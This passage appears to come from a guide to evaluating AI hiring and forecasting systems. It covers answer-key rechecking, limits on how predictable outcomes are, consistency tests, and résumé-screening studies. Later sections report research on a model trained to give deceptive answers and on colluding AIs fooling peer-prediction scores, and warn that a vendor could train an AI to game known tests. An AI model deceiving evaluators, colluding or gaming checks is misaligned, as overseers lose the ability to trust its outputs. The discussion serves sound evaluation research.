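The AI's score before any rechecking is 78%. If experts correctly recheck only the 220 cases where the AI's answer differs from the key, they will find that the AI was right in 135 of them, and its score will rise to 91.5%. That is higher than the true figure of 90% because the recheck leaves out the 15 cases where the AI's answer matches an error in the key.

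The overstatement is larger for weaker systems. An AI that is right 70% of the time would score 74.5%. The overstatement is largest for an AI that has learned the key's mistakes, since one that copied this key exactly would have no disagreements to recheck and would score 100%. Rechecking only the AI's answers also biases comparisons with people. If an AI and a radiologist are both right 90% of the time, but only the AI's disagreements with the key are rechecked, the AI will appear to lead by 91.5% to 78%.

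This matters less in theoretical physics, where answers are long numbers or formulas. An AI is unlikely to reach an expert's wrong number by accident, though it could by relying on the same flawed source. Some of Chandra and colleagues' experts also used AI tools while solving their problems, which could also lead both to make the same mistake. Ansari and colleagues avoided the one-sided check when they audited CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials. Experts reviewed every question, whatever the AI had answered, and repaired 29 of the 49 they kept. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

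Santhoshkumar's recheck was one-sided because it covered only the human listener's labels that all seven AI labellers contradicted. A second hearing showed that three of the listener's 197 labels were wrong. The agreement among the AI labellers is weaker evidence than it seems, since all seven were Gemini models from Google and may make the same mistakes. Correcting three labels could change a score by only about 1.5 percentage points.

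An evaluator who can't recheck every case can recheck all the disagreements and a random sample of the matches. The 1,000-case example has 780 matches. If experts review 100 of them and find two shared mistakes, the best estimate is about 16 among the 780, which lowers the AI's score from 91.5% to 90%. Because the sample contains so few mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is wide, from about 86% to 91%.

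The employer could do this for its "qualified" and "not qualified" decisions, because the applications are still there for someone else to read.

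## Estimating how predictable the outcome is

A second reader can check whether an applicant was qualified, but can't find out from the application how the applicant's first year at work will go. A recruit may do badly because of an illness or a new manager that the application couldn't have mentioned. The predictability limit is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the information available when the decision is made. Without an estimate of this limit, the employer can't tell whether its AI's correlation of .20 is poor or close to the best possible.

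An employer can't tell from a spreadsheet whether a recruit's low rating was unfair or the result of bad luck, such as a bereavement. A second supervisor's opinion can help correct an unfair rating, but extra ratings can't make a bereavement predictable.

### Two parts of prediction error

Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. People who look identical in the available information will still have different outcomes, but any method has to give them the same prediction. The spread of their outcomes around the group's true average is therefore irreducible. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and that average, and a better method or more training cases could reduce it.

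For example, if half of a group of identical-looking recruits earn a rating of 4 and half earn a 2, the best prediction for all of them is 3, which is always wrong by 1 point. An AI that predicts 3.5 is wrong by 0.5 for half of them and by 1.5 for the rest, so its average squared error is 1.25. Of that, 1 is irreducible error and 0.25 is learning error.

The interviews revealed events that happened too late for the survey to record, such as the death of Bella's father, and facts that it could have recorded but didn't. An elderly neighbour got a girl called Lola ready for school each morning while Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities. Lola's grade average was 3.75, but the best algorithm predicted 3.04. Some survey answers were also too coarse. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option, but the two fought physically and her mother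 sometimes threw her out. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 2.71 for Hennessey, but she reported 1.25.

Adding people to a dataset reduces only learning error, while adding facts about each person reduces irreducible error. The extra facts can also increase learning error, because the model has more to learn from the same number of cases. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with 1,000 facts and every pairing of them would have 500,500 quantities to estimate, whereas the researchers who predicted Lola's grades had 2,121 training cases.

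### The best correlation the employer could see

Say that the best possible forecast would correlate .60 with true performance among all applicants. Two things would keep the employer from seeing a correlation that high:

1. Hiring narrows the range of scores. With a U ratio of 1.25, the Case II formula in reverse lowers .60 to .51 among the recruits.
2. Rating errors lower it again. With a reliability of .60, the analyst multiplies .51 by √.60, or .77, and gets .40.

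If the employer could rate all 1,000 applicants just as reliably, only the second step would apply, and the best forecast would correlate .46 with the ratings.

The AI's .20 should therefore be compared with about .40, not with 1. Perfectly reliable ratings would raise the .40 to .51, but raising it further would require better information about applicants. The calculation assumes that hiring narrowed the best forecast's range as much as it narrowed the AI's. If hiring narrowed it less, the limit among recruits would be closer to .46.

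The same assumptions divide the variation in ratings into four parts. The figures are for all applicants, as if each had a rating.

| Part of the variation in ratings | Share | What would reduce or use it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating error | 40% | More supervisors per recruit |
| Real differences that the application doesn't reveal | 38% | More information before hiring; a shorter gap before the rating |
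| Differences the AI could have predicted but didn't | 16% | A better model; more training cases |
| Differences the AI predicts | 6% | |

An employer that saw only the last row might replace the AI, but even a perfect replacement could predict only 22% of the variation.

The assumed .60 is plausible for an employer that uses tests and interviews, since the six selection methods that Sackett and colleagues combined had a joint validity of .61 on their revised figures. The limit is probably lower for an AI that reads only application forms. If the best forecast from the forms correlated .40 with true performance, the highest correlation the employer could see among its recruits would be .26, and the AI's .20 would be a good result. If the best forecast correlated .80, the employer could see up to .57, and .20 would leave a lot of room for improvement.

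### How predictable people's lives have proved

The best-known attempt to measure a limit of this kind is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which produced the predictions for Bella and Charles. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe the challenge in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Its 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families, most of it from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's eviction and material hardship, and a caregiver's layoff and job training.

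The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best models scored about .2 for grades and hardship (a correlation of about .45) and about .05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. Three of its variables described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes.

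Predictions were also poor when researchers tested hundreds of outcomes from the same study instead of six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used more than 15,000 features from the first nine years to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and tested the selected ones on families kept out of the training. The median R² was .03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. A correlation of .20 corresponds to an R² of about .04.

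Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was .63 for whether the child's caregiver was married to the other biological parent, .62 for the child's height and .53 for household income. But complex models added little even for these outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues compared each selected model with a regression that used a single automatically chosen feature. The median advantage of the complex model was .01, and it was only .06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The advantage for height was .29, but the simple model matched the complex one once the researchers gave it a second feature, the child's height percentile at age nine.

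Scales that combined several questions were somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes (median R² of .06 versus .02). One would expect this if random errors in individual answers partly cancel out, as they do when an employer averages several supervisors' ratings.

These results may not apply to an AI in use. Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead, while social services often predict weeks or months ahead. They used half of the available families, keeping the rest for a later check, and didn't try newer models already trained on many kinds of tables. On the other hand, changes between generations didn't affect their models, as they would a working system.

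Predictions about people other than teenagers can also be inaccurate. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an R² of .013 for the best of several models that predicted individual lifespans from basic social and demographic facts.

### What a failure to predict can prove

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, takes the similar errors made by so many teams as a sign that some people are intrinsically hard to predict, whatever algorithm is used. Yan and Rahal (2025) object in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that a limit applies only to a given set of information. An outcome that nobody can predict from a survey might be easy to predict from data that nobody collects yet.

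Yan and Rahal call error irreducible only if it comes from pure chance. They count it as reducible if it comes from an imperfect model, a badly measured outcome, or missing or badly measured inputs. By their definition, the error in Lola's prediction was reducible, because a better survey would have asked about her neighbour. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible because no algorithm could have removed it with the data at hand. Yan and Rahal conclude that failing to predict an outcome cannot prove that it is unpredictable, because researchers can never know that they have eliminated all three sources of reducible error.

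Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the Challenge would reveal a general limit only if the models were varied enough, and the data large enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible one. The low scores would also have to come from chance, not from missing information or a poor choice of outcome measure. The teams' methods were varied, but 4,242 families is a small number for 12,942 variables, and the interviews showed that useful information was missing.

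The families were also poorer than average, and adolescence is a volatile time. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties that predicted hourly wages with an R² of .53. They think the Challenge supports the narrower claim that, with the data usually available, predictions of many life outcomes will probably be inaccurate, especially for young and marginalised people.

The objection is sound. Poor predictions by one AI, or even by 160 teams, don't show that job performance is unpredictable. But better AI may not close the gap, because some of it may be chance. A limit can also still be useful to an employer, which has to choose between applicants with the information it has now.

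### Plateaus across methods

If very different methods all reach about the same score, they may have extracted all the predictive information in the data. The evidence is stronger if adding more cases no longer improves the score. But a plateau is little evidence of whether other kinds of information would improve predictions, as a recent Dutch competition shows.

In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had 147 researchers predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. One dataset, drawn from government registers, included about 4 million people for training. The best model's F1 score was .59, where 1 is perfect. Two much more elaborate models, one of them a large language model, scored .57. Training on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved the predictions.

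A model trained on a survey, with known outcomes for only 987 people, scored .76, compared with .59 for the earlier model. Part of that lead came from the higher birth rate in the survey sample, and with equal birth rates the survey model scored .63. When the researchers tested both models on the same people, the survey model was still more accurate. The survey data included whether people intended to have a child, which the registers didn't record. An evaluator with only the earlier results might have taken .59 for the limit.

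A plateau is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of how predictable the outcome is. The limit for the register data is at least about .59, because a model has reached that level, and the limit with better information is higher.

### Cases that look the same

Identical cases give more direct evidence. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, group cases that share every recorded feature and use each group's average outcome as the prediction. With enough cases in every group, no method using the same features can do better. They then calculate how much of the possible improvement over a naive guess a theory achieves:

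completeness = (error of naive guess − error of theory) ÷ (error of naive guess − lowest possible error)

A standard theory of how people value gambles had a mean squared error of 67.38, which is hard to interpret by itself, but the theory was 95% complete. The best tested theory of how people try to imitate random coin flips was only 24% complete. The employer's AI predicts 6% of the variation in ratings when 22% is predictable, so it would be just over a quarter complete.

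This works well when there are few possible patterns, as in the coin-flip data, which had only 128. If most groups contain one or two cases, their averages are poor predictions for new cases, and the lowest possible error will look higher than it is. Testing on the same records used to calculate the averages makes it look lower than it is. *A Model-Agnostic Algorithm for Bayes Error Determination in Binary Classification* (2021) describes how to compute the highest accuracy any model could reach on a given dataset of categories with a yes-or-no outcome. If every application in the dataset were unique, that figure would be 100%, regardless of how predictable the outcomes were for next year's applicants.

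Evaluators can use similar cases when they have no identical ones. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) tests methods that predict each case from its nearest neighbours and convert the error rate into upper and lower bounds on the best possible accuracy. For example, if 32 out of 100 pairs of near-identical recruits have one success and one failure, the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if every recruit's more likely outcome has an 80% chance, and 68% if both outcomes are equally likely for the recruits in 64% of the pairs and the rest are certain. These bounds assume a very large sample, and they depend on which recruits the evaluator treats as similar.

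### Simulating known chance

Where scientists have measured the role of chance, an evaluator can simulate it. Sivak and colleagues created an artificial population in which the only personal facts that affected childbearing were age, partnership and the wish for a child. They used medical data to draw conceptions and miscarriages at random, and allowed for failed contraception. A model given all three facts about everyone could then make errors only because of chance.

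Its F1 score for the survey population was .94 if 1% of births resulted from failed contraception and .86 if 17% did. For the register population, the scores were .96 and .88. Chance in conception and pregnancy therefore explains only part of the gap between the best real models and perfect prediction. The simulation leaves out job losses, separations and changes of mind, so the true limit may be lower. But some of what it treats as chance might be predictable from genetic or health data, which would raise the limit. An employer is unlikely to have comparable figures for how often illness or a bad manager spoils a recruit's first year.

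### Limits from human disagreement

If 60% of people would label a text's emotion as "anger", no system can match a randomly chosen labeller more than 60% of the time on that text. Averaging this figure over many texts gives the limit on how often any system can match a labeller, but a few labellers per text can't measure it well. With a 60–40 split in the population and three labellers, all three will agree 28% of the time, and otherwise two will outvote one. On average, about 76% of the three will choose their most popular label, so the estimated limit will be about 76% instead of 60%. Careless labelling lowers the estimate, because it adds disagreement that has nothing to do with the text.

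Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows how much the choice of correction matters. The main dataset, GoEmotions, has an average of 3.41 labellers per text. A widely used classifier was wrong 39% of the time when choosing among seven categories of emotion. Inoshita's estimate of the share of those errors that no classifier could have avoided ranged from .38 to 1.03, depending on the statistical method.

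A figure of .38 would mean that most of the classifier's errors are avoidable and that developers should keep improving it. A figure of 1.03 would mean that it makes fewer errors than the best possible classifier. Since that is impossible, Inoshita treats any figure above 1 as a warning that something is wrong with the estimate or the data, not as evidence of superhuman skill. The only claim that held under the least favourable method was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable. That claim applies only to these labellers, categories and written texts, and a system that could also hear the writer speak might do better.

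Estimates of predictability have been wrong in other fields too. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025), an image model made fewer errors than the minimum estimated by an earlier method. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) finds that common estimates of how well a model could predict brain recordings are too low. It also notes that the true limit would be lower if the aim were to predict only what most people's brains have in common. The employer could likewise try to predict either one supervisor's opinion or what supervisors would generally agree on.

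### Reporting the limit as a range

With 200 recruits and no two identical applications, the employer can't estimate its limit precisely. It can be sure only that no forecast will correlate more than about .77 with ratings whose reliability is .60, apart from luck or a bias that the forecast shares with the supervisor. Anything narrower depends on an assumption, which the report should state along with the information used. For the invented employer, the entry might read:

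- Information: application forms as submitted this year, without interviews or tests
- Outcome: one supervisor's rating after a year, with a reliability of .60
- People: the 200 recruits, with a U ratio of 1.25
- Assumption: the best possible forecast correlates between .40 and .80 with true performance among all applicants
- Highest correlation the employer could expect to see: .26 to .57
- The AI's result: .20, or 35% to 78% of the highest
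- What would change the range: a work test before hiring, a second supervisor's rating or a different gap before the rating

The last percentages are calculated as if .20 were exact. Its confidence interval runs from about .06 to .33, so the AI could be much further from the limit or already at it.

A result can also exceed a correct limit by luck. *ProbabilityBench* uses invented cases whose exact probabilities are known, and notes that a model's accuracy on one set of outcomes can exceed the best accuracy anyone could expect on average. If the employer's limit were exactly .40, a perfect forecast tested on 200 recruits could easily score anywhere from .28 to .51. One result of .45 would not disprove the limit, but several similar results on new recruits would mean the employer had set it too low.

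The range can also guide spending. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a model far below the limit may improve a lot with the same information, while one close to the limit needs new information to improve. The employer can't yet tell which case applies to its AI, but it could try another model on the stored applications within days, and give next year's applicants a short work test to see how much the extra information helps.

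## Tests that need no outcomes

The employer can find some of its AI's faults without waiting for ratings. It can use the stored applications to check within days whether the AI gives the same person the same score twice, ignores details that shouldn't matter, and scores a better application higher. Software engineers use similar tests on programs when nobody knows the correct output.

| Test | What the employer does | What a failure proves |
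|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Scores the same application several times | Chance affects the scores |
| Irrelevant change | Changes the name, the wording or the order of presentation | Something other than qualifications affects the scores |
| Relevant change | Adds or removes a qualification | The AI misses or misjudges something the job advert asks for |
| Coherence | Asks for several linked probabilities | At least one of the probabilities is wrong |

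### Scoring the same application twice

Suppose the employer runs the AI twice on all 1,000 applications and the two sets of scores correlate .80. This correlation is the reliability of the AI's scores, just as agreement between two supervisors estimates the reliability of their ratings. If the scores follow bell curves, about 70 of the top 200 applicants in the first run would fall outside the top 200 in the second.

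Reliability also limits validity. Each score has a steady part, which is the average the AI would give that application over many runs, and a random part that changes with every run. The random part can't help to predict anything, so:

validity = validity of the steady part × √(reliability of the scores)

No correlation can exceed 1, so validity can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. With a reliability of .80, the limit is .89 whatever outcome the employer chooses; with .25, it would be .50. The rule assumes that the random part of a score is unrelated to the outcome, which would be false if supervisors saw the score from that run and let it influence their ratings.

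For this employer, randomness is a minor problem. The AI's fully corrected validity is .32, and removing all the randomness would raise it only to .36 (.32 ÷ .89). Averaging four runs would be an easy way to raise it to about .35.

An AI can be perfectly reliable and still be a poor judge. If it gave one point for every ten words in an application, it would give the same application the same score every time, but the scores might have nothing to do with the applicants' work. A vendor could also make scores perfectly repeatable by saving the first score for each file and returning it whenever that file was resubmitted, but this would preserve any chance error in the first score.

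Exact repeats can also miss most of the instability. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked two older OpenAI models differently worded questions about the same future events. They also repeated identical questions, and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the large differences between forecasts. The employer should therefore reword and reformat some applications as well as rerun them unchanged.

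### Failures in a strong judge

Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating the board changes nothing about the game. Leela usually evaluated the original and rotated positions similarly, but in one case its estimated chance of winning changed by 69 percentage points. At least one of those two evaluations must have been badly wrong. Failing such a test proves that the AI made a specific mistake, but not that it is a poor judge overall or a worse judge than a person.

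The same approach works for decisions whose right answer is disputed. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, then asked again after making some of the criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse. A lawyer can see that this is wrong without knowing which defendants deserved bail.

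### Résumés with a known better answer

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* applies these ideas to hiring. The researchers collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and used AI to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. AI models then wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, and stronger and weaker versions that differed from it by one to three qualifications. Nine language models compared the résumés in pairs and could pick one or decline to choose.

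The researchers also made pairs with equal qualifications but different signals of race and gender, such as names or awards from professional associations. The right response to these pairs was to decline to choose.

| Model | Picked the better résumé, one qualification apart | Picked the better résumé, three apart | Declined to choose between equals (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 95% |
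| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 96% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 95% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 91% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% | 96% |

The first two columns of results are for résumés that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. Most models did slightly better on those that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Larger and newer models generally did better, so today's models would probably beat all nine.

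An evaluator needs both equal and unequal pairs, because a model that never chose anyone would score 100% on equal pairs alone. For example, Llama 3.3 70B picked the better résumé less than half the time when the two differed by one qualification, but 94% of its errors across all unequal pairs were refusals to choose, which a recruiter could review. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were picks of the weaker candidate.

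When the researchers made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, White men tended to have the lowest selection rate, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When a person reworded the instructions, the average share of correct picks fell by only 6 percentage points, but Gemma's fell from 96% to 69%. An employer that changes its instructions should therefore repeat the tests.

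The researchers call a model's share of correct picks its "criterion validity". Personnel psychologists would use that term for a correlation with an outcome such as job performance, which this study didn't measure. The study bases its right answers on the job advert, so if an advert asks for a certificate that makes no difference to the work, a model still gets credit for preferring candidates who have it. The researchers call good results on their tests necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring. But good results are necessary only if the advert is right, because an AI that had correctly learned to ignore the certificate would fail the tests.

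AI wrote the test material, and two of the nine models tested had written the résumés. Neither consistently did better on its own résumés. The researchers also tested the models on résumés adapted from real ones on Reddit. The models' share of correct picks was 9 percentage points lower on average, but their ranking stayed much the same. Real applicants may also have different strengths, such as a degree for one and five more years of experience for another. A test built by adding and removing qualifications has no right answer for that choice.

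### Six ways to ask for a judgment

The way an employer asks for a judgment can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, made 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by adding and removing qualifications. They tested four models, with 20 runs for each résumé, and asked for judgments in six forms: a yes-or-no shortlist decision, a mark from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

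The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs a model's average judgment fell after a résumé lost three required qualifications.

| Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For one software job, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the three qualifications were removed, yet it shortlisted both versions every time. The comparison somewhat favors the 0-to-100 scores, because even a tiny drop counts and random variation alone would lower about half of them. With only one qualification missing, the scores fell in 11 to 14 of the jobs, which is still better than chance.

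Scores from different models aren't interchangeable. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlist decisions and found values from 53 to 73. An employer that kept a cut-off of 60 after changing models could get a much longer or shorter list.

The models differed widely on the checklist, which should have been the easiest form to verify. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the missing required qualifications and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. In comparisons, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer that uses comparisons should run each pair in both orders and send the case to a person if the answer changes.

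GPT-5.6 wrote these résumés, and people with experience in the relevant fields checked the intended ranking. They agreed with it in about 80% of 186 judgments, even though the form highlighted the edits. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements about which résumé is better.

Names had no statistically significant overall effect, but some individual scores differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. An evaluator needs repeated runs with each name to tell whether the name or ordinary randomness caused such a gap.

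### When the evidence is too thin

A candidate who doesn't mention testing software in an interview may still know how to do it. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) examines when an automated interviewer should withhold judgment. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 540 interview answers for jobs in software, customer support and operations. Some answers were meant to show the skill being assessed, some to show bad practice, and some to leave out too much to tell whether the candidate had the skill. Each came in three wordings.

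Alsayed's full procedure works in four steps:

1. An AI looks for evidence on three criteria and quotes the passages it relies on.
2. A program checks that the quotations appear in the answer. This catches invented quotations, but not a real quotation that the AI has misunderstood.
3. The candidate advances if there is good evidence on all three criteria, and fails if there is evidence of bad practice on any of them. Otherwise the system defers the decision.
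4. If three wordings mean the same thing but don't all lead to the same decision to advance or fail, the system defers all three.

In the final test of 216 answers, the last step withheld 11 decisions, 10 of which had agreed with the reference judgments. All 10 came from sets in which two wordings had advanced and the third had been too unclear for the AI to decide. In an earlier round, the same step withheld 26 decisions, 11 of which had disagreed with the reference judgments. Instability therefore did not consistently indicate error, and in the final test the rule mainly sent more cases to a person.

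A simpler method, which only scored the answers, disagreed with the reference judgments in 2% of its decisions, compared with 4% for the full procedure. But it decided only 71% of cases, while the full procedure decided 85%, and it may have avoided more of the hard ones. The reference judgments are weak evidence of what was right. They came largely from AI, mostly from the same family of models that wrote the answers, so the judge and the reference could easily have shared mistakes.

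### Probabilities that have to fit together

If the employer asks for probabilities instead of scores, it can check them against one another. Suppose the AI gives a recruit an 80% chance of staying a year, and a 50% chance of a good rating if they stay. The chance of both must then be 40%. If the AI says 60%, at least one of the three figures is wrong, though the employer can't tell which from this check.

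Fluri and colleagues tested the forecasts of two OpenAI models for consistency. GPT-4, the stronger model, did much worse on a rule linking conditional probabilities than on a simpler check. It broke the rule by a wide margin in 59% of cases, while its probabilities for an event and its opposite were far from adding up to 100% in 11%. Telling the model to consider each question together with its opposite cut that 11% to 3%, but large differences between its forecasts for rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17% of cases.

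*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions between forecasts by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. If an AI gives a recruit a 60% chance of staying two years and a 60% chance of leaving sooner, a gambler could sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the recruit stays and the other paying $1 if the recruit leaves. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out $1, whatever the recruit did.

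They ran ten such checks on a range of AI forecasters and compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy once the answers were known. Forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to be more accurate, with correlations of .62 and .49 on two sets of questions. The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, with correlations of .92 and .71. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was unreliable, with a correlation of .60 on one set and −.36 on the other.

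These correlations don't show that making an AI consistent will make it accurate. They come from a small number of forecasters, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster with no information about the questions would pass several of the checks by answering 50% every time.

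### Scoring forecasters by agreement

Another approach scores forecasters against each other instead of against the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with good forecasting records into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. In an experiment on questions with known answers, these forecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the actual outcome, and both were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy.

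The method depends on what forecasters expect of one another. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could win by all giving a careful estimate of 500 million, but also by all saying 100 million after a quick search, or zero without doing any work. The low-effort answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the work and expects careful forecasters to reach the same answer.

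Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information they think nobody else has. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 0.5%.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a related method, peer prediction, to language models. A separate model estimates the probability of one AI's answer before and after reading a second AI's answer. The second AI's score is the natural logarithm of the later estimate divided by the earlier one, so a rise from 20% to 40% scores about 0.69 and a fall from 20% to 10% scores about −0.69. The idea is that an AI that understands a problem gives answers that help predict what others will say, including some of their mistakes.

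The model that predicts can be much weaker than the ones it scores. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores from a model with 135 million. The larger model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost.

The scores' correlation with accuracy was .80 in mathematics and .82 in biology, but .02 in the humanities and −.56 in general knowledge. Hiring judgments may be more like the last two, since they often depend on facts about a workplace that can't be worked out by reasoning. In one test with four AIs, the scores favoured deceptive answers when at least two of the AIs were deceptive. The scores held up better with a smaller predicting model, but the method's mathematical guarantees don't cover AIs that collude.

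Honest AIs can cause the same problem if they share a mistake. Suppose five AIs estimate the chance that a career changer will do well, and the true figure is 60%. Four of them learned from similar text and say 30%, while the fifth says 60%. A test that scores each AI against the median of the others would rate the four as exactly right and the fifth as 30 percentage points off. Adding more AIs trained on similar text would make the wrong answer look better supported.

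### An AI that passes everything

A vendor that knows which tests an employer will run can train its AI to pass them. Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI trained for consistency could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting any better. They suggest having a second AI search for new checks that the first is likely to fail. An employer could similarly keep some test cases secret and write new ones for each version of the AI.

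A poor judge can pass tests of these kinds even when they are kept secret. For example, a simple program might count how many of the advert's qualifications appear in an application and ignore everything else. It would give the same application the same score every time, and changing the applicant's name would not affect it. Adding a listed qualification would always raise the score, and equally qualified applicants would always tie. The program could beat all nine language models on the pairs of résumés described earlier.

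But if the listed qualifications have nothing to do with who does the job well, the program's scores would not correlate with performance. The program would also give full marks to anyone who copied the advert into their application. To find out whether the qualifications matter, the employer would need evidence of how people with and without them perform.

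## Comparing the AI with people and simple rules

The hypothetical employer has to fill 200 jobs whether or not it uses the AI, so the AI's corrected validity of .32 matters mainly in comparison with the alternatives, which might be the employer's own recruiters, a checklist or an older test. Published averages give only a rough idea of how good these are. It is better to have the AI and the alternatives score the same applicants, then check all the scores against the same outcome and correct them by the same methods.

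### When a shared flaw cancels out

Random error in supervisors' ratings lowers every selector's correlation with those ratings by the same proportion. Suppose an AI's scores correlate .32 with recruits' true performance, and a checklist's correlate .25. Against ratings with a reliability of .60, the correlations drop to .25 and .19. Their ratio stays the same, so the employer can see which is better without knowing how unreliable the ratings are. Luck has a similar effect, since an event such as a recruit's bereavement can upset a good forecast whether it came from the AI, a person or a checklist.

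The error still narrows the gap from .07 to about .05, and a narrower gap takes more recruits to detect.

### When the outcome favours one selector

Errors cancel only if they are unrelated to both selectors' scores. Suppose a manager interviews applicants, helps choose whom to hire and rates the new hires a year later. The manager and the AI are equally good, each with a validity of .30, but the manager's first impressions also influence the later ratings, so they correlate .25 with the errors in those ratings. The AI's scores then correlate .23 with the ratings and the manager's correlate .39. Correcting for the ratings' unreliability raises these correlations to .30 and .50. The employer needs ratings from someone who took no part in the hiring and hasn't seen either set of scores.

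*Street-Level AI* (2025) compares language models' rankings of homeless households with two existing scoring systems. The outcome was whether caseworkers had given a household intensive help, such as supportive housing. All the rankings predicted this weakly, and the language models did no better than the existing scores. But caseworkers are supposed to use those scores, which gives the scores an advantage, and the caseworkers' own judgment would have matched the outcome perfectly because the outcome was their decision. The comparison therefore can't show whether the models, the scores or the caseworkers would have been best at picking the households that most needed help.

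Decisions can also change the outcomes used to check them. Imagine 100 children who will come to harm if nobody visits. Hotline workers send someone to 60 of them, and the visits protect 45. The records then show harm to 15 of the 60 children the workers flagged and to all 40 they missed, so the workers seem to have ranked the children backwards. An AI trained on these records could learn to rate children as safe when visits would protect them, which would make it look more accurate than the workers. The same could happen in hiring if the employer gave extra coaching to recruits with low scores.

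*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes the remedy of using only cases that received the decision in question, such as children nobody visited. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every type of case sometimes went without a visit. An employer that asks a language model to write the analysis should state the method and these conditions in its instructions. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without guidance, the five newest used a suitable method in 23% of their child welfare analyses, 2% of their healthcare analyses and 78% of their employment analyses. When the instructions named the target, the assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of all the analyses were suitable.

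Comparing selectors only among people who were hired also puts whichever selector the employer relied on at a disadvantage. Suppose the employer hired the 200 applicants with the highest marks from recruiters, and among those hired, the marks and the AI's scores both correlate .20 with the ratings. They look equally good, but hiring narrowed the range of the marks much more than the range of the scores. After corrections for unreliable ratings and for each selector's range restriction (Case II for the marks, Case III for the AI), the recruiters' validity is .50 and the AI's is .45. Using the same U ratio for both would hide the recruiters' lead.

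### Human judgment against formulas

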